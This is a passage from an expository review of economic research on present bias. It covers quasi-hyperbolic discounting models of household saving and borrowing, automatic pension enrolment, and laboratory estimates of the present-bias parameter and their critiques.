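The present-biased population is closer to the data on every row. The response to predictable income is especially informative because people who can borrow and save freely should adjust their spending when they learn about a pay rise, not when it arrives. Present-biased households adjust when the money arrives because they have little cash and are often near their credit limits. Exponential discounters with a lower δ would also respond more strongly, but they would reach their fifties with far too little wealth to match the data.

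The simulations match the survey less well in detail. Both simulated populations hold far too large a share of their wealth in liquid form. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that this may be because real illiquid assets are easier to sell than the one in the model, and because checking accounts pay less than the model's 3.75 percent. Liquid savings also grow too little with age in the present-biased population. In the survey, the proportion of households with more than a month's income in liquid assets rises from 19 percent among those in their twenties to 71 percent among those aged 70 and over, but in the simulation it rises only from 34 to 46 percent.

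The close match for all ages combined is therefore partly the result of offsetting errors. Compared with the survey, present-biased households hold too much cash when young and too little when old. From age 60, the exponential population is closer to the survey.

Some of the comparisons are also inexact. The survey figures for card borrowing leave out households without a card, and the average debt figure includes households of all education levels, not only high school graduates. Spending may fall at retirement because people have more time to do things for themselves, or because poor health forced them to stop working, and the model includes neither effect.

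### Jumps in saving and shorter periods

Models of sophisticated people can predict behaviour that nobody expects to see in real households, because each self tries to influence the next by choosing how much wealth to pass on.

In a variation on the 300-unit example, the person cannot borrow and will receive 100 units of income in period 3. She still has logarithmic utility, a β of 0.5, a δ of 1 and three periods to provide for. Her period-2 self will spend all of the first 200 units she passes on and save a third of anything above that.

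With 541 units at the start, she spends 361 in period 1 and passes on 180, all of which her next self spends. With 542 units, she spends only 321 and passes on 221, of which her next self spends 214 and saves 7. One extra unit of wealth makes her cut her spending by about 40. She wants her next self to save, which happens only if she passes on a large sum, so at some level of wealth she switches from passing on a small sum to a large one.

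With more periods, earlier selves respond to this jump and create further jumps. Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, solve a model with yearly periods and a β of 0.5. At some levels of wealth, a windfall of one penny makes the person cut her spending for the year by roughly 40 percent.

The model can also have several equilibria, because each self bases her choice on what she expects later selves to do, and more than one set of expectations can prove correct. Harris and Laibson (2003) report in *Instantaneous Gratification* that Krusell and Smith demonstrated this for a discrete-time model without risk. Two people with the same preferences, income and wealth could then save different amounts, and the model would not predict how much either would save.

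Researchers used to work around these problems. In a 1998 simulation, Laibson and two colleagues would have preferred a β of about 0.6 but assumed 0.85 because severe jumps appeared when β was below 0.8. Others assumed that people are completely naive and so have no reason to manipulate their later selves.

Angeletos and colleagues simulated sophisticated households with yearly periods and a β of 0.7, so their simulation could have the same numerical problem. The problem is unlikely to explain their main results, though, because their naive households behaved almost identically and cannot produce strategic jumps.

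Laibson and Maxted's remedy is to shorten the periods, which works because chance matters more relative to expected income over short periods. Suppose a household expects $50,000 a year, and shocks to its income and expenses have a standard deviation of $10,000. Over a twenty-fifth of a year, or about two weeks, it expects $2,000, and the standard deviation is also $2,000, because good and bad luck have less time to cancel out. Today's self can then no longer precisely control how much wealth the next self will have, so she has less to gain from trying.

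Laibson and Maxted find that when periods last about two weeks or less, the jumps fade and the exact length hardly affects spending. As the periods shrink towards zero, the results approach those of Harris and Laibson's continuous-time model in *Instantaneous Gratification*. Harris and Laibson prove that this model has only one equilibrium and that spending changes smoothly with wealth. Spending also rises with wealth if the long-run discount rate is at least as high as the interest rate.

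Shortening a model's periods reliably removes badly behaved equilibria only if shocks are frequent. Laibson and Maxted show that these equilibria can otherwise survive however short the periods are. Short periods are also more realistic, since people seem to think of "now" as lasting hours or days rather than a year.

### Spending out of windfalls

Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2024), in *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy*, use a continuous-time model to study how homeowners respond to government payments. The simulated homeowners have risky incomes, a liquid savings account, a mortgage and a credit card with a limit. They can turn home equity into cash by taking out a larger mortgage, but must pay a fixed cost to do so. In the present-biased version, they are fully naive. Maxted and colleagues set up the model to reproduce average card debt and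 the average size of mortgages relative to house values.

In the model, present bias raises the quarterly marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of a windfall spent within a quarter, from 4 to 14 percent. When spending includes purchases of durable goods, the share rises from 13 to 30 percent. Most studies of real households put the quarterly MPC at 15 to 25 percent for nondurable goods, and at two or three times as much for all spending. The present-biased model reaches only the lower end of these estimates, but the exponential version falls well short of them.

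Much of the increase comes from homeowners who have reached their card limits. This fits earlier evidence that people spend more when banks raise their card limits. Maxted's formula assumes that nobody is at a limit, so it does not apply to the people with the least access to cash.

Models with exponential discounting can also produce high marginal propensities to consume. Maxted and colleagues object that these models often use lower credit card interest rates, or higher returns on illiquid assets, than households face. Their own model doesn't need these adjustments, but it leaves out renters, who occupy about a third of American homes.

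The model also reproduces researchers' finding that homeowners spend more out of a cash payment than out of an equal rise in their home equity, because they have to refinance before they can spend the equity.

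## Illiquid assets, postponed enrolment and retirement wealth

Present bias makes it hard to hold on to cash, but a present-biased person does not necessarily retire poor. The simulation by Angeletos and colleagues cannot show whether present bias lowers retirement wealth, because it held total wealth fixed. The effect depends on whether the person can spend the savings before retirement, and on whether they ever get round to saving.

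### The golden eggs argument

Laibson named his 1997 paper after the goose that laid golden eggs. Like a house or a pension, the goose was worth a great deal over the years but very little to an owner who wanted everything at once. The people in his model are sophisticated and can hold two assets that pay the same interest. They can spend the liquid asset at any time, but they must arrange to sell the illiquid one, or borrow against it, one period ahead.

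This delay is enough to protect savings. Suppose the person with 300 units, a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1 divides her wealth between the two assets in period 0, before she can spend anything. She keeps 100 units liquid and puts 200 into the illiquid asset. In period 1 she would like to spend 150, but she has only 100 available. She also chooses how much of the illiquid asset to sell for period 2. Periods 2 and 3 are both in the future, so β doesn't affect how she divides money between them, and she sells half. In period 2 she again wants to spend more than 100 and can't. She ends up spending 100 in each period, which matches her long-run preferences.

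Present bias therefore affects how people spend their liquid wealth but not how fast they run down their illiquid wealth. In Laibson's model of a whole economy of such people, the long-run capital stock depends on δ and not on β. A δ of 0.98 produces a capital stock of about three years' output, the historical American figure, however low β is. Like the wealthy hand-to-mouth, these people spend all their liquid money, so their consumption rises and falls with their income despite their illiquid wealth.

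Easy credit removes the protection that illiquid assets provide. The table shows the effect in the model of letting people borrow instantly against these assets. The last column gives the one-off payment that would compensate them for the change.

| β | Capital in years of output, without instant credit | Capital in years of output, with instant credit | Compensation, as a share of one year's output |
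|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 29.5% |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 9.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

Laibson suggested that this might help explain why Americans began to save less. The share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1989, and personal saving fell from an average of 7.3 percent of disposable income in 1946–84 to 5.3 percent in 1985–94. The timing is consistent with his suggestion, but many other things changed over those years.

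The model explains how people keep wealth better than how they build it up. Its consumers always spend at least as much as they earn from work. Laibson replies that most real saving out of pay consists of commitments such as pension contributions and mortgage payments, which people don't decide on afresh each month. That is plausible, but people first have to join the pension plan or take out the mortgage.

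### When people can always borrow

Maxted argues that illiquid assets may not protect savings at all. In his model, as in Laibson's, β has no direct effect on decisions about the illiquid asset, since moving money into or out of it changes only what future selves can spend. But in Laibson's model a shortage of liquid wealth stops people from spending more, whereas in Maxted's they can always run down their liquid savings or borrow. They never need to touch the illiquid asset, so a commitment device that only locks it up doesn't stop them from overspending.

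In the 300-unit example, suppose that a lender offers interest-free loans against the illiquid asset. The person then spends 150, 100 and 50, as if she had never locked any money away.

Charging interest on borrowing helps her only slightly. Suppose she reaches period 2 with 100 units to hand and another 100 due in period 3. She will borrow unless the interest rate is at least 100 percent per period. At 25 percent she borrows 20, so she spends 120 in period 2 and has 75 left for period 3. With an interest-free loan she would have spent 133 and had 67 left. She pays 5 units in interest, but it restrains her enough to leave her slightly better off by her long-run preferences. In Maxted's model, where each self controls spending only for an instant, this gain disappears. There, a penalty on borrowing or early withdrawal helps a present-biased person only if it would also help an exponential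 discounter, who has no reason to penalise herself.

It follows that a present-biased person and an exponential one with the same income and balances put the same amount into the illiquid account. Maxted points out that this result shows only that β has no separate effect on how people divide their wealth, and does not settle whether making an asset illiquid raises saving. The two people can still retire with different pensions, because the present-biased person spends more at every level of wealth. Her balances fall behind, and she then pays in only what an exponential person with those smaller balances would.

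The economist Taha Choukhmane, who discussed Maxted's paper at a meeting in 2022, compared the result to the Modigliani–Miller theorem in corporate finance, under which a firm's mix of debt and equity does not affect its value. Few people think the theorem's conditions hold exactly. It is useful because anyone who believes that debt matters has to say which condition fails. Choukhmane listed three assumptions behind Maxted's result, at least one of which must fail if illiquidity is to matter for present-biased people:

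- **Borrowing limits never bind.** A person can always borrow a little more at some price.
- **Borrowing terms come from outside the model.** This would fail if, for example, lenders designed their offers with present-biased customers in mind.
- **The equilibrium is Markov.** Each self looks only at current income and balances. A personal rule such as "never touch the pension, and if I break the rule once I'll stop trusting myself" depends on past behaviour, so the assumption excludes it.

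The first assumption is the easiest to doubt, because how much people can borrow matters as well as the price of borrowing. Someone with $3,000 left on her credit card and $106,000 in a retirement account can't easily overspend by $106,000 unless she withdraws the money. Maxted accepts that if borrowing limits bind, present-biased people may want illiquid assets because these leave their later selves with nothing more to spend.

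### What self-control is worth, and why few people buy it

To measure the harm from present bias, Maxted imagines a perfect commitment device that makes all of a person's future selves behave as if β were 1. In return she pays a permanent tax on her consumption. The tax that exactly offsets the benefit is

1 − [α^ρ/(1 − ρ + ρα)]^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here α is an exponential person's spending divided by the present-biased person's spending at the same income and wealth. A naive person with a β of 0.5 and a ρ of 2 spends 1.41 times as much as the exponential person, so α is 0.707 and the break-even tax is 17.2 percent. For a sophisticated person with the same ρ, the tax is 11.1 percent if β is 0.5 and only 2 percent if β is 0.75. The tax rises steeply as β falls because overspending reduces wealth year after year.

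The formula contains no term for wealth, income, interest rates or illiquidity, so even when the harm is large, a person can't reduce it by rearranging her finances. Maxted calls this the present-bias dilemma. A government, however, can tax overspending and return the revenue, for instance as a subsidy to saving.

If the model is right, it helps explain why people seldom pay to restrict their own access to money. Strotz regarded low-interest Christmas savings clubs as an example of people doing so, and Laibson noted that over two-thirds of American households' domestic assets in 1994 were illiquid. But people buy houses to live in and use pensions partly for the tax relief, so these holdings are weak evidence that they want commitment. Naivety is a simpler explanation for the low demand. A fully naive person would pay nothing for even a perfect commitment device, because she believes her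 present bias is about to end. Even a sophisticated person may want to keep some money accessible for emergencies.

### Putting off a decision to save

Most workplace pensions require people to enrol before they start saving. Suppose that the effort of choosing a plan and filling in forms reduces utility by 10 units once, and that being enrolled adds 1 unit in every later period. With a δ of 0.96, the later benefits are worth 0.96/(1 − 0.96), or 24 units.

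An exponential discounter values enrolling now at 24 − 10, or 14, and enrolling one period later at 0.96 × 14, or 13.4, so she enrols now. A naive person with a β of 0.5 halves the benefits but not the immediate cost, so she values enrolling now at 12 − 10, or 2. If she waits a period, β also applies to the cost, and enrolling is worth 0.5 × 13.4, or 6.7. She therefore decides to enrol next period and is confident that she will. But she then faces the same choice and postpones again, so she never enrols, although she always thinks enrolling is worthwhile.

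| | Enrol now | Enrol next period | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (β = 1) | 14 | 13.4 | Enrols at once |
| Naive (β = 0.5) | 2 | 6.7 | Never enrols |

A sophisticated person is also tempted to delay, but she knows she will be tempted again next period. With these numbers, she would accept a delay of up to 30 periods but would rather enrol now than wait longer, so she eventually enrols. If enrolling cost 1 instead of 10, she would delay by at most one period, while the naive person would still never enrol.

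A very small cost can stop a naive person from enrolling. She keeps postponing whenever the cost exceeds βδ/(1 − βδ) times one period's benefit, which here is 0.92. If she reconsiders every day, with a β of 0.5 and a daily δ close to 1, the threshold is about one day's benefit. A worker who gives up $1,500 a year in employer contributions loses about $4 a day, so she would put off the paperwork if she would pay more than about $4 to avoid doing it today.

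Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects*, model this kind of postponement over a working life. The households in the model hold ten jobs of five years each and then retire on a public pension worth two-thirds of their pay. Each employer offers a retirement account and adds 50 cents to every dollar the worker contributes, up to 6 percent of pay. Changing the contribution rate takes very little effort. Exponential households retire with savings worth 14 years' pay, while naive present-biased households never enrol and retire with no savings.

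Present bias can cause low retirement wealth even when people cannot withdraw money from the account early. This prediction depends heavily on people being naive about their future present bias and on the default being to save nothing.

### What automatic enrolment achieved

Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs new workers up at a default contribution rate, and they have to act to opt out. In the model by Beshears and colleagues, this default makes no difference to exponential households, who would choose their preferred rate anyway. Naive present-biased households stay at the default for the same reason that they previously contributed nothing.

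But their savings may not last until retirement. When they change jobs, the money moves to an account from which they can withdraw it early for a 10 percent penalty. With a β of 0.65, households spend everything they saved in each of their first five jobs. If β is below about 0.58, they reach retirement with only what they saved in the last job. Making the accounts fully illiquid would solve the problem in this model, but its households can't borrow, so Maxted's objection does not arise.

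Early research on automatic enrolment focused on participation. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2019) reports that several studies, beginning with Madrian and Shea (2001), found that automatic enrolment can double the share of workers in a plan, even though workers remain free to choose. In a review, Laibson, Madrian and Choi report increases of 26 to 91 percentage points.

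Participation is a poor guide to wealth, though, because some automatically enrolled workers would have joined later anyway. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* charts participation among new workers by month. By the second month, about 95 percent of automatically enrolled workers were participating, compared with about 55 percent of those who had to opt in. By the twentieth month, the opt-in group had reached 80 percent.

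Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tried to measure how much of the effect on saving remains in the long run. They studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises the contribution rate each year unless the worker opts out), or both. At each firm they compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before, nearly 120,000 workers in total. For each worker they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance as the worker actually had after withdrawals. They assumed that people who left would behave the same way in their next job, under a similar plan.

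Automatic enrolment raised this rate by 0.6 percent of income, or $360 a year for someone earning $60,000. Escalation added 0.2 percent of income at firms that already enrolled workers automatically. A few months earlier, Choi and colleagues had put the escalation figure at 0.3 percent. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6 percent. Extrapolating from workers' first year, as the early studies did, would have given 2.6 percent.

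Several factors account for the difference. Workers who had to opt in raised their contributions faster and closed much of the gap. Only 40 percent of those still employed on the first escalation date accepted the increase in their contributions, and fewer did so on later dates. Many workers left their jobs before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions. Those who left also cashed out 42 percent of their balances.

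Nine firms are a small sample, and workers elsewhere may accept escalation more readily. In plans run by the fund manager Vanguard, about 60 percent accept it. When Choi and colleagues assumed that rate, the gain from escalation alone rose to 0.9 percent of income.

In a large study that Choi and colleagues cite, additional unsecured debt also offset about 20 percent of the pension saving that automatic enrolment created. This gives some support to Maxted's view that people overspend by whatever means remain available, but most of the saving remained after accounting for this borrowing.

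### Present bias or another kind of inertia?

Workers who stick with a default may be naive and present-biased, but they may also find it costly to change. Using data from over 100 American plans and a representative British panel, Choukhmane (2025) finds that a switching cost of about $250 can account for the observed behaviour. Earlier researchers needed costs in the thousands of dollars because they treated workers who did not enrol as giving up the benefits for good. Costs that large made ordinary inertia look implausible. Choukhmane allows these workers to catch up by contributing more later, as many do, so delay costs them less and a smaller switching cost can explain it.

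The simplest model of naive present bias, in which people never enrol, doesn't predict this catching up. That doesn't rule out present bias, since a naive procrastinator would enrol on an unusually easy day if the effort required varied. Inertia also weakens when the default is unattractive. Laibson and Beshears (2025) study a plan with a default contribution of 12 percent of income, in which the employer matched only contributions above that level. After a year, 25 percent of workers had not opted out, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed at 12 percent had lower incomes than their contribution rate would suggest, so the people least able to afford the default often kept it.

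Some of the long-run shrinkage looks more like planning than impatience. In the *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane examines British workers who moved to an employer with an opt-in plan. Those whose previous employer had been required to enrol them were 13 percentage points less likely to join the new plan. A patient person with a switching cost would respond this way, because people who already have some pension savings have less need to add to them. Part of the difference may also have come from workers who expected the new employer to enrol them soon.

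An experiment in Afghanistan provides more direct evidence for present bias. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as matching half of their contributions. After further experimental treatments, the researchers attributed the effect largely to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through the options. Either cause could produce the same inertia in an ordinary pension plan.

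Present bias fits early withdrawals better than a switching cost does, because cashing out takes some effort and often incurs a tax penalty. But someone who has just lost her job may need the money even if she is patient. Some withdrawals are also involuntary. During the period that Choi and colleagues studied, an employer could close a departing worker's account if it held less than $1,000 and send her a cheque.

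## Measuring present bias in the laboratory

Economists cannot easily distinguish present bias from impatience using bank balances, so they have also tried to measure β directly in experiments. There they control the options and the dates, and can ask someone to make the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the moment arrives.

### Sooner or later money

The oldest design uses money payments. An experimenter finds the amount today that a person considers as good as $50 in one month, and then the amount in one month that she considers as good as $50 in two months. Suppose her answers are $42 and $47. If every extra dollar adds the same utility, then 42 = βδ × 50 and 47 = δ × 50, where δ is the monthly discount factor. Dividing the first equation by the second gives a β of about 0.89. An exponential discounter would give the same answer to both questions.

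Experimenters usually find these amounts with a price list, a column of choices between a fixed payment and one that changes from line to line. The line where the person switches from one payment to the other shows roughly where she is indifferent. Experimenters often pick one line at random and pay her what she chose on it, which gives her a reason to answer truthfully.

Some laboratory studies made present bias look common. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) cites two in which nearly half of the subjects made inconsistent choices. Of these inconsistencies, 60 percent were in the direction of present bias in one study and 80 percent in the other.

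Extra dollars add less and less utility. The arithmetic above ignores this, so it can make a person look more impatient than she is. Convex time budgets deal with the problem by letting her divide a sum between two dates. She might have $20 to allocate, give up $1.11 of the later payment for each dollar she takes sooner, and then repeat the task at other interest rates. How her choices change with the interest rate shows how quickly extra dollars lose value to her. The experimenter can then estimate δ from how she splits the money in general, and β from how the split changes when the sooner date is today.

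### Why money is a poor probe

β applies to utility, and a payment adds utility when a person spends it, which may not be when she receives it. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $103 in a month, and can borrow on a card at 22 percent a year, or about 1.7 percent a month. However present-biased she is, she should take the $103. If she wants to spend $100 tonight, she can charge it to the card, repay $101.70 next month and keep $1.30. Her choice shows only that the experimenter's interest rate is higher than her card's.

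Few people seem to reason this way. In the money experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, choices implied yearly discount rates of 40 to 140 percent, well above what credit cards charge. They also cite a study in which explaining the borrowing argument to subjects had little effect. Money choices therefore don't cleanly reveal interest rates either.

Doubts about payment can also look like present bias. A later payment might never arrive, or might be a nuisance to collect, while cash today has neither problem. *Temptation* (Reddinger 2025) describes a 1995 experiment with hypothetical money in which 82 percent of subjects preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 percent preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. When every payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving, the two figures were 39 and 33 percent, so most of the apparent present bias disappeared once the immediate payment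 was no longer certain. Other experimenters made sooner and later payments equally reliable and convenient, and found almost no present bias over money on average.

### Dividing work between two dates

Using boring work to measure present bias avoids many of these problems, because subjects can't save or borrow it outside the experiment. Augenblick and colleagues recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study. The tasks were transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and completing lines in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates, with a task in one week replacing between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in the other. In week 2, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The computer then picked one decision at random for them to carry out.

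Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so subjects chose when to work but not how much to earn. They also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week before making any decision, so logging on was equally inconvenient each time and they knew how tedious the work was.

For the 80 people in the main analysis, the average allocation to week 2 fell from 26.6 tasks when they decided in advance to 24.1 when week 2 arrived. To turn this into an estimate of β, Augenblick and colleagues assume that in week 2 a person minimises

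(e₁ + 10)^κ + βδ⁷(e₂ + 10)^κ

Here e₁ and e₂ are the tasks she does this week and next, 10 stands for the compulsory tasks, δ is a daily factor, and κ measures how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. In week 1 both dates are in the future, so β drops out. When one task now replaces one task next week, her best choice in week 2 satisfies

((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(κ − 1) = βδ⁷

The estimates are 0.89 for β, 1.59 for κ and 1.00 for δ. With 50 tasks to divide, someone with these values would plan 25 for each week. When the first week came, she would do 21.5 and leave 28.5 for the second.

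In weeks 1 and 4, the same people divided money between dates three or six weeks apart and received any same-day payments in cash. Their β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 using only the three-week delays, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Augenblick and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that present bias was equally strong for work and money.

Individuals varied considerably around these averages. For effort, 56 percent of people had an estimated β below 0.99, but 29 percent were biased towards the future, doing more work on the day than they had planned. A person's β for money barely predicted her β for effort (correlation −0.05).

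In week 4, before a second round of work, subjects could choose whether their advance decisions or their later ones were more likely to count. Favouring the advance decisions is a form of commitment, and 59 percent chose it when it was free. These people had cut their week 2 work by 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 among those who preferred flexibility. This suggests that some people recognise their own present bias. Subjects placed little value on restraining it, though, since 91 percent preferred flexibility once commitment cost 25 cents.

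### How much of their own bias people foresee

Choosing commitment suggests some awareness of present bias but doesn't measure β^E, the β that a person expects her future selves to have. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, measured β^E by asking people to predict their own choices. Of the 138 people who started their three-day online experiment, 115 finished. The main estimates use 80 of these and exclude people who had missing data, never varied their choices, or often broke basic rules, for example by choosing to work less when the pay was higher.

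Participants chose how much typing to do that day and on later days, at several rates of pay, and predicted some of their later choices. They received all their earnings on the third day, so work and pay were both immediate on that day, while on the first two days the pay was still in the future. Cerrone and colleagues could therefore estimate present bias over effort and money separately. Earlier experiments that measured β^E had to assume that the two biases were equal.

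People chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, but predicted a gap of 10 percent. Depending on the assumptions, the estimates for effort range from 0.70 to 0.79 for β and from 0.80 to 0.88 for β^E. For money, β lies between 0.95 and 1.09 and is statistically indistinguishable from 1. When Cerrone and colleagues impose the older assumption, β is 0.71 and β^E is 0.74, which makes people look almost fully aware of their bias.

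The best guess is therefore that people foresee part of their present bias, but the evidence on how much is weak. Estimates from the model that treats work and money separately are statistically consistent with both full awareness and complete naivety. Roughly three-quarters of participants did anticipate the direction of their bias.

Unlike Augenblick and colleagues, Cerrone and colleagues find that people with more present bias over effort also have more present bias over money, with a correlation of 0.75. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because they estimate both biases from the same choices, so a chance error in one estimate can carry over to the other.

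### Pooling the estimates

Averaging published estimates can exaggerate present bias if researchers report their results selectively. Suppose the true β is 0.95. In a small study with a standard error of 0.1, present bias is statistically significant only if the estimate is below about 0.80. If researchers tend to abandon or rewrite studies without a significant result, the small studies that are published will greatly overstate present bias. In a large study with a standard error of 0.02, any estimate below about 0.96 is significant, so selection distorts the results much less.

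A funnel plot, which shows each estimate against its precision, can reveal selective reporting. Without such reporting, imprecise estimates should scatter about evenly on both sides of the precise ones. If those on one side are missing, analysts can estimate how far this has shifted the average and correct for it.

For *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles. They found present bias on average, large differences between studies, and modest selective reporting in favour of present bias. The type of reward explained more of the differences than anything else they examined. Reddinger reports that in the published version, after correcting for selective reporting, they found no present bias over money and an average β for effort between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the correction method.

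*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies with a wider range of methods. After correction for selective reporting, its estimate of β for money is 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias over effort is stronger than over money but weaker than over rewards that people consume. Because saving involves giving up consumption, the effort experiments may understate the present bias that affects household saving.

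Laboratory experiments may also understate present bias because they usually carry out only one decision, picked at random, so each choice probably won't count. Reddinger tested whether this matters by having online workers divide 360 short counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They decided on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. When each decision had a 10 percent chance of counting, the estimated β was 0.895, close to the figure from Berkeley. In another version, workers whose Wednesday choice would count were told so before they made it, and the estimate fell to 0.281.

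A β of 0.281 means that a task today feels as unpleasant as three and a half such tasks next week. This estimate is far below others from the laboratory, and it comes from a single experiment in which each person made only one decision under certainty. But the direction of the effect matters for saving, because shoppers are certain to get what they buy.

### When a changed plan is not present bias

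All the effort studies treat a change between the advance choice and the later one as a sign of present bias. People also change their plans because their circumstances change. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of a person's choices:

- **Stationarity.** Judged from one date, her choice between two payments depends on the gap between them and not on how far off they are.
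- **Time invariance.** She makes the same choice about "now or in a week" whatever the date on which she faces it.
- **Time consistency.** Her ranking of two payments on fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The beta-delta model assumes time invariance, so in that model only a failure of stationarity can make someone inconsistent. An experimenter who asks all the questions on one day has to make the same assumption to infer inconsistency from the answers.

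Halevy tested it with first-year economics students in Vancouver, who attended weekly classes and so could collect later payments without an extra trip. He found the smallest payment each student would accept for waiting a week for $100. He asked first about waiting from today, then about waiting from week 4 to week 5, and in week 4 he asked the second question again. The table illustrates each pattern with invented dollar amounts, and its last column gives the number of students who showed it.

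| Pattern | Asked today, about today | Asked today, about week 4 | Asked in week 4, about week 4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer throughout | $103 | $103 | $103 | 41 |
| Present bias, as in the beta-delta model | $106 | $103 | $106 | 3 |
| The reverse bias | $103 | $106 | $103 | 9 |
| Only the answer in week 4 differs | $103 | $103 | $106 | 25 |
| Only the first answer differs | $106 | $103 | $103 | 15 |
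| All three answers differ | $106 | $103 | $105 | 24 |

Of the 117 students, 3 fit the beta-delta pattern exactly, and treating answers within $1 of each other as equal doesn't raise that number. In a second experiment, 5 of 59 students fit it exactly. A single-day experiment would have missed the inconsistency of the 25 students whose answer changed only in week 4. It would also have led to the wrong prediction that the 15 students whose first answer differed from the others would break their plans.

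Lack of cash explains some of these changes. Twenty-five students refused even $110 a week later in at least one of the choices involving immediate money, and only 4 of them gave the same answer on both dates. They include 18 of the 37 students who became less patient than they had planned. Someone who is short of cash this week but was not a month ago will behave this way without any present bias. The same problem would affect experiments on households with little liquid wealth, whose behaviour present bias is supposed to explain.

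Halevy's results concern money, so they are weaker evidence against present bias over consumption. But he also criticises the Berkeley effort experiment. Subjects made their first decisions in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the later ones were nine times as likely to count. He argues that the unequal odds alone could have produced inconsistent choices. In a replication with equal odds, people still did less work than they had planned, but the difference was significant only at high interest rates.

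Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, raise a more general difficulty. Suppose a worker must do either 25 or 21 tasks next Wednesday and postpone the rest. Nine times out of ten she will be a little tired, and doing only 21 will be worth $1 more to her than doing 25. One time in ten she will learn that the following week is very busy, and doing 25 will be worth $20 more. In advance, the expected gain from doing 25 is 0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $1, or $1.10, so she plans 25 tasks. She then cuts back on nine Wednesdays out of ten, even though she has no present bias.

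Strack and Taubinsky prove that if people have a favourite option and like other options less the further those options are from it, revised choices refute time consistency only when people always reverse their earlier ranking of two options. Experiments rarely find this. Even a strong tendency to put off work is therefore compatible with time consistency, unless the researcher makes assumptions about what people learn between the two choices.

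Asking the worker how much she would pay for the longer day can solve the problem. In advance, she would say $1.10. On the day, she would pay $20 one time in ten and would need $1 in compensation the other nine times, which also averages $1.10. A present-biased worker's average would be lower on the day than in advance. The experiment by Cerrone and colleagues comes closer to this method than the Berkeley one, because their participants traded effort against pay.

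The demand for commitment is also hard to explain by new information alone. Someone who expects to learn something useful before Wednesday should want to keep her options open, yet the people who cut their work most at Berkeley were the ones who chose to restrict themselves. This supports present bias, but so few people would pay for the restriction that it doesn't show the bias matters much to them.

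### Mistakes that look like present bias

People may also misjudge delayed payments because the calculation is hard. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with choices they call atemporal mirrors. Instead of valuing $50 paid in twelve months, a person values an immediate payment of $50 reduced by 4 percent twelve times in a row. The correct answer is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Since nobody has to wait, impatience and temptation can't affect her valuation.

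In one experiment, 500 people each answered 18 problems about delayed payments and 18 "mirrors", in which the payment shrank a number of times instead of being delayed. The problems came in random order. In the mirrors, people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. This makes them look very impatient over short delays and more patient over long ones, as in hyperbolic discounting. The implied yearly discount factor rose by 0.056 for each extra year of real delay and by 0.048, or 86 percent as much, in the mirrors. Fitting the beta-delta model to the mirrors gives a β of 0.85, although the true value is 1 by design. People who put a low value on a mirror also tended to put a low value on the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34.

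Two other tests support the same conclusion. In choices that people were confident in and made again when retested, discounting departed from the exponential pattern only a tenth as much as in the remaining choices. Choices became more hyperbolic when Enke and colleagues wrote the amounts of money or the dates as algebraic expressions, such as (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12 for $40, and added a time limit.

Critics have attacked the use of mirrors in a companion experiment on risk. According to the research blog Data Colada, 75 percent of participants in that experiment made errors on the comprehension questions, so the similarity between mirrors and real gambles may reflect confusion about the instructions. Oprea replied that the critics' conclusion depends on using medians, and that the averages still show the original pattern when these participants are excluded. If mirrors are unusually confusing,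 the mirrors in the time experiment could exaggerate the mistakes people make about ordinary delays. But the results on confidence and algebra don't depend on mirrors.

A small present bias over money remains after allowing for mistakes caused by complexity. Enke and colleagues also postponed both payments by the same four or six months, which kept the wait between them, and so the difficulty of the problem, the same. People became slightly more patient, and their implied yearly discount factor rose by about 0.03 to 0.04. The size of this effect was unrelated to how uncertain people were about their answers, and the effect went the other way in the mirrors. The effort experiments also guard against mistakes caused by complexity, because they compare choices made in advance and on the day over the same delay.

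### How long does "now" last?

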